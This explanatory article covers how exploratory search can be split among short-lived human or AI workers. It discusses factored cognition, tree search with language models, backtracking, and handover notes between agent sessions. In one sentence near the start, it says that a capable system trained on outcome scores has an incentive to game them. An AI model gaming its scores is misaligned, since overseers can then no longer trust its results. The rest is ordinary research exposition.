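# Distributing exploratory search across many short-lived workers

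## Why an exploration is hard to split among short sessions

Exploratory search is problem solving by trial and error. Someone tries an approach, sees it fail, works out what the failure implies and tries something else. Nobody can list the necessary steps in advance. Hunting for a bug in an unfamiliar program usually works this way, and so does looking for a proof. One person with a few free weeks can manage it because they remember what has failed when they choose the next attempt. When the search is split among many workers who each see it only briefly, that memory has to be kept somewhere outside the individual workers.

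The push to divide work into very short sessions, lasting minutes rather than weeks, comes largely from AI safety research and from a hypothesis called factored cognition.

### Factored cognition

*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, uses a thought experiment to introduce the hypothesis that people can answer hard questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to a worker who need not know the whole. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can look up facts, do some sums and weigh a few considerations, but she can't learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a question in it. She can clearly do more if she has 100 assistants, each a copy of her with 15 minutes to work, who are so fast that their answers come back at once. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, that second layer alone provides 2,500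 hours of thinking, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. The question is which tasks would stay out of reach if more layers were added.

A group of a hundred can always match one person by letting one member do the whole job, so the hypothesis is trivial unless no member is allowed to do a large part of it.

Safety researchers care about this because of a problem with training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A model could learn to imitate human judgments of the designs, but those may be poor. It could instead learn from how transit systems turn out, but each data point takes ten years to arrive. The paper proposes iterated amplification, which builds the missing training signal out of easier questions. A human expert receives the question and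 asks a copy of the model a subquestion, such as what construction will cost. The expert reads the answer, asks another, such as which groups of riders each design serves badly, and writes a final answer after a fixed number of subquestions. The model then trains on the pairs of questions and final answers. This makes its copies slightly better assistants, which helps the expert give slightly better answers, and the cycle repeats.

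Short tasks are also easier to oversee. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts supervising a system's outcomes with supervising its process, the steps it takes to reach them. Outcomes are slow to arrive for the questions that matter most, and a capable system trained on outcome scores has an incentive to game them. Supervising the process avoids both problems, but only if someone can divide the work into short tasks that make sense on their own. A person can then demonstrate each task for a model to imitate and judge the model's attempt in minutes, though sound pieces may not add up to a sound whole. Ought regards dividing work in this way as the fundamental problem to solve.

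Christiano and colleagues thought it likely that people can split real problems into pieces for separate workers, but left a convincing demonstration to later work. They note that copies of a model have no office politics and needn't run at the same time, since each can start when the one before it has finished. The collaboration also doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy alone, that is enough to train on. They concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. This hardly matters for training, because the model ends up answering directly, without the decomposition. But it does matter when a chain of ten-minute workers has to find the proof itself.

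### Known parts and unknown parts

Some work is easy to split. To translate a forty-page report, an editor can give one page to each of forty translators, along with a list of how to render names and technical terms. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses "recipe" to mean a program that lays out how to break down a task, and here the editor can write the recipe before anyone starts. If the translator of page 17 falls ill, only page 17 is missing. A translated page is fairly long, but that does no harm because hardly anyone working on the other pages has to read it.

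An exploration can be just as small and still be hard to split among short sessions. Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving*, an account of their psychological theory as it stood in 1970, uses the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a different digit, the addition must be correct, and the solver is told that D is 5. The rightmost column is then 5 + 5, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over. Suppose the solver now guesses that R is 9. In the next column, L + L + 1 must end in 9, so L is 4 or 9, and it must be 4 because R is already 9. No contradiction appears until a column further left, where O plus E gives O again. That works only if E is 0 or 9, but T is already 0 and R is 9, so the guess was wrong.

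The solver has also learned from it that E must be 9. This gives the solver a reason, which nobody had before, to ask which A, doubled, with or without a carry, gives 9. (It is 4, with a carry, so L must be at least 5.) A manager dividing up this puzzle in advance might have given ten people one digit each to try for R. One of them would discover that E must be 9, which would make much of the others' work pointless, and nobody would have been assigned to find A given that E is 9.

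Most real work mixes the two. Ought sketches a process for finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular reader. The reader clarifies the question, searches for papers, screens them for relevance and bias, and combines those that pass. These steps are listed in a fixed order, but if no study passes, the reader relaxes the question and returns to the search. How to relax it depends on why the studies were excluded.

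Iterated amplification also allows a little exploration. The expert sees each answer before choosing the next subquestion, so they can immediately drop a line of inquiry that turns up nothing. But the number of subquestions is fixed, and an exploration that needs more has to be continued by someone who didn't take part in the earlier work.

An exploration is even harder to split when the parts of the problem are tightly coupled. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026), Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares two programming projects. Many AI agents can work in parallel to write a C compiler. But a program that simulates the early universe is a chain of calculations in which a small numerical error near the start shifts everything after it, and finding the error means tracing the whole chain. Mishra-Sharma thought a single agent working in sequence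 might be better suited to the simulation.

### Search as a tree of states

Simon and Newell describe a problem solver as moving from one state of knowledge to another. A state of knowledge is whatever the solver knows about the problem at that moment and can retrieve in a fraction of a second. From any state, the solver can take a step to a new one, or abandon it and continue from an earlier one. The solver therefore chooses both which state to continue from and what to do there. Together, the states and steps form a tree.

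A worker is a person, model call or agent that works on part of the search and then stops. A session is the limited stretch of time or context in which one worker works. The state is the partial solution plus the information from which a worker continues. After one column of the puzzle, the state is D = 5, T = 0 and a carry of 1. A branch is a line of attempts that starts from a given state, such as everything that followed from guessing R = 9. Backtracking means abandoning a branch and resuming from an earlier state, as when the solver rubs out R = 9 and L = 4 but keeps T = 0.

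A dead end is a branch that somebody has tried and judged not worth continuing. In the puzzle, contradictory digits prove that judgment correct, but often the grounds are much weaker. Simon and Newell report that people proving theorems in logic would turn away from an expression because it looked too complicated to work with, and another worker could reasonably disagree with that judgment.

A verifier is a procedure outside the worker that scores or checks a candidate solution. Here the verifier is ordinary addition, and anyone can confirm in half a minute that 526,485 plus 197,485 is 723,970 without knowing how the solution was found. Verifiers matter a great deal when workers come and go, because nobody has to trust the worker who produced a solution that passes. But a verifier that works only on finished solutions doesn't help a worker choose between two half-finished ones.

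Most of the skill lies in that choice. There are 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to the nine remaining letters, and at five tries a minute a solver would need a month or more to go through them. Many people finish in ten minutes because they work on the most constrained column first. A solver who makes no mistakes can settle six letters this way without guessing, leaving only the digits 2, 3 and 6 to place. The method works only if the solver knows, at every step, everything the earlier steps established.

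The same theory also offers an argument for spreading a search over many workers. People hold only a few symbols in short-term memory and need five or ten seconds to store one more durably. Simon and Newell use this to explain why chess players follow one line of moves until they can evaluate it, then return to the starting position before trying another. A computer program with plenty of memory can instead keep a list of every position it has reached and always resume from the most promising one, which they argue is more efficient and which an unaided person can't do. A search that keeps its states on paper or on disk could work like the program, but the solver would have to record those states, including any half-formed sense of which branch looked promising.

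Some of what a solver knows may never have been put into words. Someone who reaches a hard exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually done the easier ones before it, and that practice gives them a sense of what to try. A newcomer with ten minutes to spend on the same exercise hasn't had that practice.

### Three kinds of short-lived worker

Someone who joins a search for ten minutes brings years of general knowledge but knows nothing about this particular search. Simon and Newell estimated that people solving problems aloud pass through roughly ten states of knowledge a minute, so a ten-minute session has room for about a hundred, minus those lost to time spent reading. People also differ, so the next person may see what the last one missed.

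In a model call, a language model receives a text and returns another. The model retains nothing of the exchange. It can read pages of notes in seconds, and an organiser can run thousands of calls at once, but they tend to behave alike because they all use the same model. A call also can't test anything by itself. The program around it has to run the verifier, save the state and decide which branch gets the next call.

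In an agent session, a model works in a loop with tools, reading files, writing code, running it, checking the result and continuing. The session is limited first by the context, which is the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, and then by the computer time reserved for it. Mishra-Sharma's example script reserves a machine for 48 hours. An agent can backtrack many times within one session, so it may have to hand over only a small part of the search to another worker. But each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic's engineers wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat.

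Evidence about one kind of worker may not apply to another. Reading three pages of notes takes up half of a person's session but very little of a model's. An agent that does well over two days may do so because it has two days, in which case its success doesn't show that ten-minute workers would do well. Findings about one model may not even apply to its successor. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the software around an agent is built on assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated. Its example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added context resets.

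### What has to pass between workers

A person who splits a problem into pieces and solves them all carries knowledge from one piece to the next without noticing. In 2018, Ought still considered it an open question how much harder decomposition becomes when the workers really are isolated. It also explored this question through a relay of programmers. For a search to continue across isolated workers, at least four things must be passed between them.

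1. Where the search stands. This is the current state, and also the earlier states that are still worth returning to. Without the earlier ones nobody can backtrack further than their own session.
2. What earlier workers have tried. This includes attempts that stopped halfway because time ran out, which are neither successes nor dead ends.
3. What they have ruled out, and on what grounds.
4. Who is doing what now. The translators have their page numbers from the start, but the pieces of an exploration come into being while it runs, and two workers who both learn that E is 9 will both go looking for A.

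The reason for ruling something out is easy to omit, and omitting it can do more damage than not recording the dead end at all. While the solver of the puzzle believed that R was 9, L could not be 8, because 8 + 8 + 1 ends in 7. In the correct solution, L is 8 and R is 7. A worker who inherits only "L is not 8" will never solve the puzzle, but one who inherits "L is not 8 if R is 9" can reconsider L = 8 once R = 9 is ruled out. Mishra-Sharma likewise asks that the progress file an agent keeps for its successors include current status, completed tasks, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed. Without those reasons and failed approaches, later sessions will run into the same dead ends.

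Giving each new worker the full record of earlier work doesn't solve the problem, because reading it takes time and attention. In its advice on building agents, Anthropic treats a model's attention as a finite budget and recommends the smallest set of useful text that will do the job. Six people with ten minutes each would supply an hour of fresh thinking if they could start instantly. If each has to spend four minutes reading the record first, the same hour takes ten people, and if reading takes eight minutes, it takes thirty. The record also grows as the search goes on, so unless somebody keeps shortening it, a new worker will eventually spend the whole session reading.

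## Branching, scoring and backtracking: tree search with language models

Workers with very short sessions can share a search if a program outside them stores the tree. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a program around GPT-4, then the leading language model. They took the idea of searching a tree of partial solutions directly from Newell and Simon. The program runs the search, and each model call does one small job, such as suggesting a next step or rating a partial solution.

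### How the program grows the tree

The designer of a tree search must first decide how large each step, or "thought" in Yao and colleagues' term, should be. In an arithmetic puzzle, a thought is one line of calculation; in a crossword, one word; and in a writing task, a plan for the whole passage. A step should be small enough that the model can suggest several different ones, but large enough to judge whether it helps. A whole book is too large, and a word fragment is usually too small.

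A state is the text of the problem followed by the steps taken so far. The program can extend it by sending the model the same request several times and collecting the answers, which works well when the possible next steps vary widely. When there are only a few sensible options, requesting a list in a single call works better, because the model has its earlier suggestions in context and is less likely to repeat them.

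Other calls then score the new states. In the arithmetic puzzle, a scoring call reads one state, tries a few continuations, applies some common sense (1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24), and rates it "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". When quality is hard to rate on a scale, as with the coherence of a passage, a call compares several states and votes for one. The program can repeat either kind of call and combine the results.

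Yao and colleagues used the scores in two ways. In breadth-first search, the program extends all its current states by one step, keeps a fixed number of the best (the beam width) and discards the rest. This version never backtracks, but keeping several branches at once reduces the risk from a mistake in any one of them. In depth-first search, the program follows the most promising branch until it is complete or its score falls too low. It then returns to the previous state and tries the next suggestion there. Cutting off a branch because of a low score is called pruning.

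### The Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13

In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers, using each number once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Each step replaces two numbers with their result, so a game takes three steps.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The program prompts the model for possible first steps, and the list includes 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13, and 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. The first of these cannot lead to a solution, but confirming that takes two more steps, so a scoring call that looks ahead only briefly might well return "maybe". The program scores each suggestion three times and keeps the best five, which we'll assume include both of these.

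In the second round, a new call receives only the numbers 6, 9 and 13. It suggests either 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9, or 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. The numbers 7 and 9 can't make 24, because their sum is 16, their difference is 2, their product is 63, and dividing them gives a fraction. A scoring call answers "impossible", and the program prunes that branch. For 4 and 6 the answer is "sure", and the third step is 4 × 6 = 24. The program has kept all three steps, which together give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

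With a beam width of five, a game needs about eleven calls to suggest steps, plus three to score each suggestion. Only the program holds the whole solution.

### What GPT-4 gained from the tree

Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 fairly hard games. GPT-4 solved 4% of them when it wrote out its reasoning in a single chain. The tree search solved 45% with a beam width of one and 74% with a width of five. Writing 100 separate chains per game solved only 49%, even though a game counted as solved if any of its chains was right. The two methods generated similar amounts of text, though the tree search cost 74 cents a game and the 100 chains cost 47. About 60% of the single chains could no longer reach a solution after their first step, often something like "4 + 9", and a chain written from left to right could not undo that step.

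One worker can suggest steps and another can score them. When GPT-4 suggested steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, tree search still solved 64% of games. With the roles reversed it solved 31%, so good suggestions were harder to get than good scores in this game.

Crosswords required a deeper search, with ten words to fill in on a five-by-five grid. The program searched depth-first for at most 100 steps. Before each call, it worked out which letters the words on the board already fixed and gave the model each remaining clue with its known letters and gaps. If a scoring call rated any remaining clue impossible to fill, the program pruned the branch. Yao and colleagues also ran the search without pruning and without backtracking.

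| Method | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain of reasoning | 15.6% | 1% |
| Full tree search | 60% | 20% |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 5% |

Removing backtracking reduced performance the most. The version without it could overwrite earlier words but had at most 20 steps instead of 100, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of backtracking. The test also used only 20 puzzles, so each one counts for five percentage points.

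Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution of four puzzles but submitted only one, because its rule for choosing a final answer picked the wrong state for the others. The search with pruning could not solve three of those four within its 100 steps. One cause of bad pruning was unusual vocabulary. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda", and a scorer that makes this mistake will reject a correct board.

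### How scoring errors add up

Suppose only one branch leads to the solution, and at each level the program keeps it with probability 0.9. The branch survives three levels with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and ten levels with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For the branch to survive ten levels with probability 0.9, the program would have to keep it with probability of about 0.99 at each level.

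The Game of 24 results give a rough idea of real per-step success rates. If failures were spread evenly over the three steps, an overall success rate of 45% would mean about 77% per step, and 74% would mean about 90%. Even a method that solves 74% of three-step games would, at the same per-step rate, fail on most ten-step problems.

With a wider beam, the right branch only has to rank among the best few states, not first. If that raises its chance of surviving each level from 0.9 to 0.97, its chance of surviving ten levels rises from 0.35 to 0.74. However, the program has to extend and score more states at every level.

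The program can also keep the states it prunes, with their scores, and return to the best of them when everything else has failed. A scoring error then delays the solution instead of ruling it out. But the program needs a verifier to know that everything else has failed, and the list of rejected states grows quickly. Scoring a state several times is of limited help because it averages out careless slips but not gaps in knowledge. For example, three calls to GPT-4 would probably all have rejected "agend".

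Widening the beam can even make the result worse. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) explain why in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. When scores are noisy, some bad candidates score highly by luck, and a program that always picks the highest scores will pick them. Adding candidates raises the highest score that luck is likely to produce. They derive a maximum useful width, which grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the difference in quality between right and wrong paths and σ is the noise in the scores. They tested three models on 5,975 questions and found that no beam width helped when branches were scored by how predictable the text was to the model, but a wide beam was worthwhile with a scorer trained to judge reasoning steps.

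One remedy is to follow the scores less strictly. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model suggest one step at a time and accept it with a probability that rises with its score, so low-scoring steps are sometimes accepted. The program builds several chains this way and takes a vote on their answers. It uses two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether a chain that continues from there is likely to end in the right answer. It needs the second because a step that only restates the problem is correct but makes no progress. Across five benchmarks, with small models, the method was more accurate on average than beam search or voting alone.

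### Backtracking inside one chain of reasoning

The single reasoning chains that did badly in 2023 could not backtrack, but developers have since trained models to do it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists several approaches: Stream of Search trains a model on written-out searches, Self-Backtracking gives it an explicit command to go back, and ASTRO turns the record of a tree search into prose that includes the mistakes and recoveries. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned similar behavior through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With such models, a single worker carries out the whole search in one long session, using its context as memory, so nothing has to pass between workers.

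Backtracking isn't always the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained very small models from scratch on Sudoku and on CountDown, which resembles the Game of 24 but has a different target each time. Some models learned from the full record of a depth-first search, including wrong turns, and backtracked within one chain. Others learned only from correct solutions and made several independent attempts. With equal computing power, the backtracking models did worse on CountDown but better on Sudoku.

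On CountDown, the search that produced the training examples solved only 57% of the puzzles, and the models copied its detours. Making the models larger didn't help. They also wrote out steps they could have skipped, and when Qin and colleagues trained a model on shortened records, it did about as well as independent attempts. Long chains also take a lot of compute, because the compute needed to generate one grows with the square of its length. CountDown with four numbers has only 1,152 possible paths, few enough for an ordinary program to check them all. The Sudoku puzzles had about 60 empty cells, so the tree was far deeper, and an attempt that never backtracks has to get every guess right.

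Further reinforcement learning on CountDown reversed some of this. The backtracking model found better strategies than those it had copied and solved nearly 70% of the puzzles. The other model became much better at solving puzzles on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones no longer helped much.

Larger reasoning models show a related weakness. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts with a sequence in which the model sees its earlier answers before trying again. Independent attempts did better on competition mathematics and on programming. Models that saw earlier answers reasoned for less time and often produced near copies. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, despite receiving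 the same error message each time. Adding up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant code made no difference, so the longer context did not cause the gap. The method of choosing the final answer was not the main cause either. Gu and colleagues held the number of answers equal, but not the computing power, so part of the gap may reflect the shorter reasoning.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of when a model can learn from its failed attempts. If each step is right with probability at most p, a chain of n steps is right with probability at most pⁿ, so the number of independent attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the problem. Reviewing failed attempts can reduce this to a polynomial number, but only if the model has a reasonable chance of finding the earliest wrong step. Rejecting that step rules out everything that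 follows from it, while rejecting a late step rules out very little. If the model notices only mistakes in the second half of a 20-step chain, it can fail a thousand times without becoming any more likely to get the first step right.

The theory also assumes that the model doesn't return to a branch it has rejected, but real models do. Wolf and colleagues count these loops among the main reasons that long chains fail. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a study of 6,000 attempts at competition mathematics by the model Qwen3-8B, distinguishes ordinary self-correction from bursts of repeated backtracking late in a chain. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model that reasons without writing anything down settled on one answer and then switched to another on 32% of questions, and it was more accurate on those questions. Another worker could not take over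 such a search halfway, because it leaves no text to read.

### When an outside tree still helps

A program that keeps its own list of closed branches can't return to them by accident. It can also run a check after every step, regardless of the model's own assessment of its progress. In *CORE*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by running Tree of Thoughts on five kinds of task with newer small models. They compared it with a vote among eight independent chains, which used a similar amount of text.

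With Qwen3-8B, tree search solved 69.5% of block-stacking puzzles, compared with 54.5% for the vote, and 88.5% of Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 79.5%. In both tasks, a program can check every step exactly. On school mathematics problems, where much of the reasoning is prose that no program can check, tree search scored 93.2% and the vote 92.2%, though there was also little room for improvement. Song and colleagues did better than both with a program that jumps back to the decision that caused a failure and records which choices conflict. But the model wrote only about 1,500 tokens when it answered directly, so the experiment doesn't show how tree search compares with a model that reasons at length.

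The nodes of a tree can also be whole answers instead of single steps. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS). In each call, the model writes a complete program, which the search scores by running it on public test cases. The search then either requests an entirely new answer (going wider) or makes a call to improve an existing one, given the earlier versions and their test results (going deeper).

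AB-MCTS chooses between options by Thompson sampling. It estimates the score each option is likely to produce and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws one random score from each estimate and takes the option with the highest draw. An option it has hardly tried has a wide range of possible scores, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As results come in, the ranges narrow and the search concentrates on the options that have scored well.

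On competitive programming problems, Misaki and colleagues found that AB-MCTS beat both independent attempts and a tree search with a fixed number of branches. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods were about equal until the budget passed 64 calls, so a smaller search would have gained little from AB-MCTS. On one of three machine learning competitions, one of the two AB-MCTS variants tested did slightly worse than independent attempts. The method also needs a reliable score for every answer.

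An outside tree is therefore most useful when something other than the model can check unfinished work, or when the compute budget is large and every answer gets a reliable score. It also suits searches too long for one session, since the states are already stored outside the worker. It adds little when the model usually succeeds unaided. Even in 2023, it raised GPT-4's score on school mathematics only from 86% to 90%. Published results are hard to compare because they measure compute differently, in calls, tokens, answers or arithmetic operations, and the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) argues for a standard way of reporting it.

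### Committing to a branch too early

When a model controls its own search, it tends to settle on a branch too soon. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution in three artificial tasks, each with a trap that looks good early on.

In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, it uncovers rewards in a tree where some branches start with high rewards and then barely improve, while others start low and end much higher. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 switches and sees only how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four switches, and no other condition gives any hint about those four.

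With 48 queries, GPT-5 reached 72%, 63% and 78% of the best possible score on the three tasks. Search programs a few lines long reached 97%, 96% and 84%. The one for HillSearch spends 80% of its queries across the curve and the rest near the best point so far. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, clustered its queries around the first decent hill, followed a poor branch to the end, and changed only a few switches at a time. Larger budgets helped the models much less than they helped the programs. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but two smaller GPT-5 models that reasoned at greater length still fell short on most of the tasks.

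JafariRaviz and colleagues then divided the 48 queries among independent runs and kept the best result. This usually helped because each run got stuck in a different place, although the best possible single run would do at least as well, since it could make all the same queries itself. For example, if a short run has a 10% chance of success and a run with four times the queries has a 20% chance, then four short runs have a 34% chance that at least one succeeds. In a separate experiment, they periodically replaced the record of past queries with a summary and let the model continue from that. The table shows the share of the best possible score that Qwen2.5-7B reached.

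| Task | One run | Four independent runs | One run with four summaries | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 33% | 66% | 52% | 97% |
| TreeSearch | 71% | 96% | 82% | 96% |
| MaxSatSearch | 45% | 63% | 66% | 84% |

For GPT-5, four runs raised the TreeSearch score from 63% to 94% but hardly changed the other two.

Training can also reduce an agent's tendency to repeat itself. In *DPEPO*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to act in four copies of the same environment at once and rewarded it for trying different things in each. The agent sees what happens in all four copies, whereas agents in independent runs see only their own. It completed 61.4% of tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, against 47.5% for the best agent that worked in one copy. Some of the gain may come from having four chances, because a task counted as done in training if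 the agent reached the goal in any of the four copies.

The HillSearch summaries in *Failing to Explore* shortened the record, but they also listed every point the model had tried, noted the unexplored gaps between them and included a question about whether the search was stuck near a local peak. JafariRaviz and colleagues tested the summaries only on Qwen2.5-7B, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a shorter context from the benefit of telling the model where the gaps are.

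## Stopping one worker and starting the next: handover notes and fresh starts

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers write programs in relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left it to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The next player received a shared document of notes and a code editor with the program so far. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players could use the website to check only a final answer.

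A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program set the wrong value for the first digit of each number, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was hardly enough. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about 0.00000001.

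The notes soon became hard to navigate, so players began to label their contributions with square brackets and strike out old text to show others what to read and what to skip. On one problem, several players spent their turns cleaning up the document and writing out next steps. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and said that in a few cases reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

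Ought did not conclude that relay work is inherently inefficient. Most players took only a few turns, but people needed several attempts before they began to set things up for the next player instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and nobody ran a controlled comparison with solo work. Players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, which is less than one person might need for the harder ones. Only 25 problems received five turns or more.

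It seemed to help when players spent part of a turn simplifying what the next person would see, kept a list of tasks with the good next steps marked, or wrote tests for parts of the problem. Such tests might have caught the bug that stopped 41 people, since the website could only show them that the whole answer was wrong.

Ought also came to doubt time limits. In a companion experiment, groups answered reading-comprehension questions by splitting them into subquestions, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The time limit made people frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary, so Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

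### The cost of reading

Suppose each worker has a ten-minute turn and adds one minute of reading to the record. The first worker has ten useful minutes, the second has nine and the tenth has one, so the first ten workers get 55 useful minutes out of 100. The eleventh worker and everyone after that spend their whole turn reading.

If a turn lasts T minutes and each session adds r minutes of reading for every later worker, worker number k has T − (k − 1)r useful minutes, and the whole chain has at most T²/2r + T/2. Longer turns help a great deal. When r = 1, going from 10-minute to 20-minute turns raises the limit from 55 useful minutes to 210.

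That is optimistic, because people who work for longer also write more. Suppose every ten minutes of useful work add one minute of reading for each later worker. After 100 useful minutes, the record takes ten minutes to read, so workers with ten-minute turns have no time left to add anything. Doubling their turns to twenty minutes only doubles the limit, to 200 useful minutes.

A fixed-length summary removes the limit. If it takes two minutes to read and two to rewrite, every worker after the first has six useful minutes. After eight workers the growing record is still ahead, with 52 useful minutes in total against 50, because nobody has spent time rewriting it. The summary is ahead by 62 to 55 after ten workers, and by 248 to 55 after 41, the length of the longest relay.

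A reader of the relay results suggested telling every nth player only to reorganise the notes. Without that instruction, players read the notes hoping to program, and tidy them only when they run out of time. Suppose turns last ten minutes, a tidy-up cuts the reading time to two minutes, and each later session adds a minute to it. The average turn then has 4 useful minutes if every second worker tidies, 5.25 if every fourth does, and 5 if every sixth does.

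By this count, having every worker rewrite the summary would be better, since it gives six. But the count assumes that a hurried two-minute summary is as good as a careful one, and a worker who only tidies has time to read everything first. On the every-fourth schedule, the record takes five minutes to read by the time the tidier arrives, which leaves five for shortening it. If the organiser waits until the record takes nine minutes to read, the tidier has one minute left.

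### What the notes lose

Models read quickly, so what a note leaves out is a bigger problem for them than the time it takes to read. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent partway through each of 75 software problems, which were rated as taking a person between 15 minutes and four hours. A second agent then continued from the same files. In some runs it had only those files, and in others it also had the full log of the first agent's actions, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields such as what had changed and what remained uncertain.

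When both agents ran on the same Qwen model, the successor took a median of 99 steps with the files alone, 41 with the full log, and 53 or 55 with the notes, counting both its actions and the results it read. The opening message was nearly nine times as long with the log as with the notes. Success rates varied much less, from 46% with the files alone to between 51% and 53% with the log or notes. A third of the interrupted problems were already solved at handover, so the successor only had to avoid breaking them. Of the 110 unsolved problems, the three successor models solved 14% to 24% from the files alone, and 24% to 28% with the kind of handover that worked best for each model. Successors without any notes struggled longest when the first agent had just seen a test fail and begun a repair, since the files don't show what failed.

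Passing on knowledge through notes is harder over a chain of handovers than in a single one. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each session was one "life" in a game, capped at 13 to 60 moves. One agent played eight lives and remembered all of them, while in the chain, eight agents played one life each and inherited only a note of up to 300 characters. This limit was long enough, because each game's designer could state all the rules within it, and an agent given that statement nearly always won.

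All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, a chain of eight agents ended up about where the single agent had been after four lives. To find out why, Liu varied what the writer of each note could see and what the next agent received. The table shows gpt-6.1-sol's results, averaged over the last four lives, on the ten games where the chain lost most.

| What each new agent receives | Score out of 5 |
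|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record and no note | 4.29 |
| No handover: one agent plays every life | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss. Limiting the record to 300 characters caused some, but most of the loss came from summarising summaries. Liu's explanation is that a rule that takes several lives to recognise appears at first only as a few puzzling observations. The agent that made them doesn't know they matter and leaves them out, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. The notes support this explanation, since a fact stated correctly in one note carried over to the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time.

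Better instructions to the writer did little. When Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, the score was 1.57. Raising the note's length limit to 1,500 characters brought the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note can include raw observations as well as conclusions.

Liu advises keeping the raw record and showing it to whoever writes the next summary. An agent can do this at every handover, but people with only ten minutes can't. This is a good argument for having an occasional worker who only reorganises, provided that worker reads the record and doesn't just polish the last summary. The coding assistant described in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) uses something between a raw record and a summary. When a session runs out of room, the agent writes a chronological account of every step, with code snippets, and a fresh session continues from it. Its developers found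 that simply asking for a summary led to poor continuations. They expect these accounts to become unwieldy on tasks that last for days, though they had no trouble over several hours.

### Chains of people improving a wheel

Psychologists study handovers between people with transmission chains, in which each participant improves something and passes it on. These experiments have used paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such work. Improvements are more likely to build up when people can teach or talk to one another. The finished object alone may be enough, since a newcomer can often tell from a simple tool how it was made. According to *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study of basket-making, this becomes less plausible as the construction becomes harder to understand.

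People sometimes hand over work very well. Liu's design copies an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of eight people took turns at an unfamiliar video game. Each person had two lives, then wrote advice for the next player. The chains improved almost as quickly as single players with unlimited lives. But people in the chains could pass on a route through the game, whereas Liu's agents faced a new layout every time.

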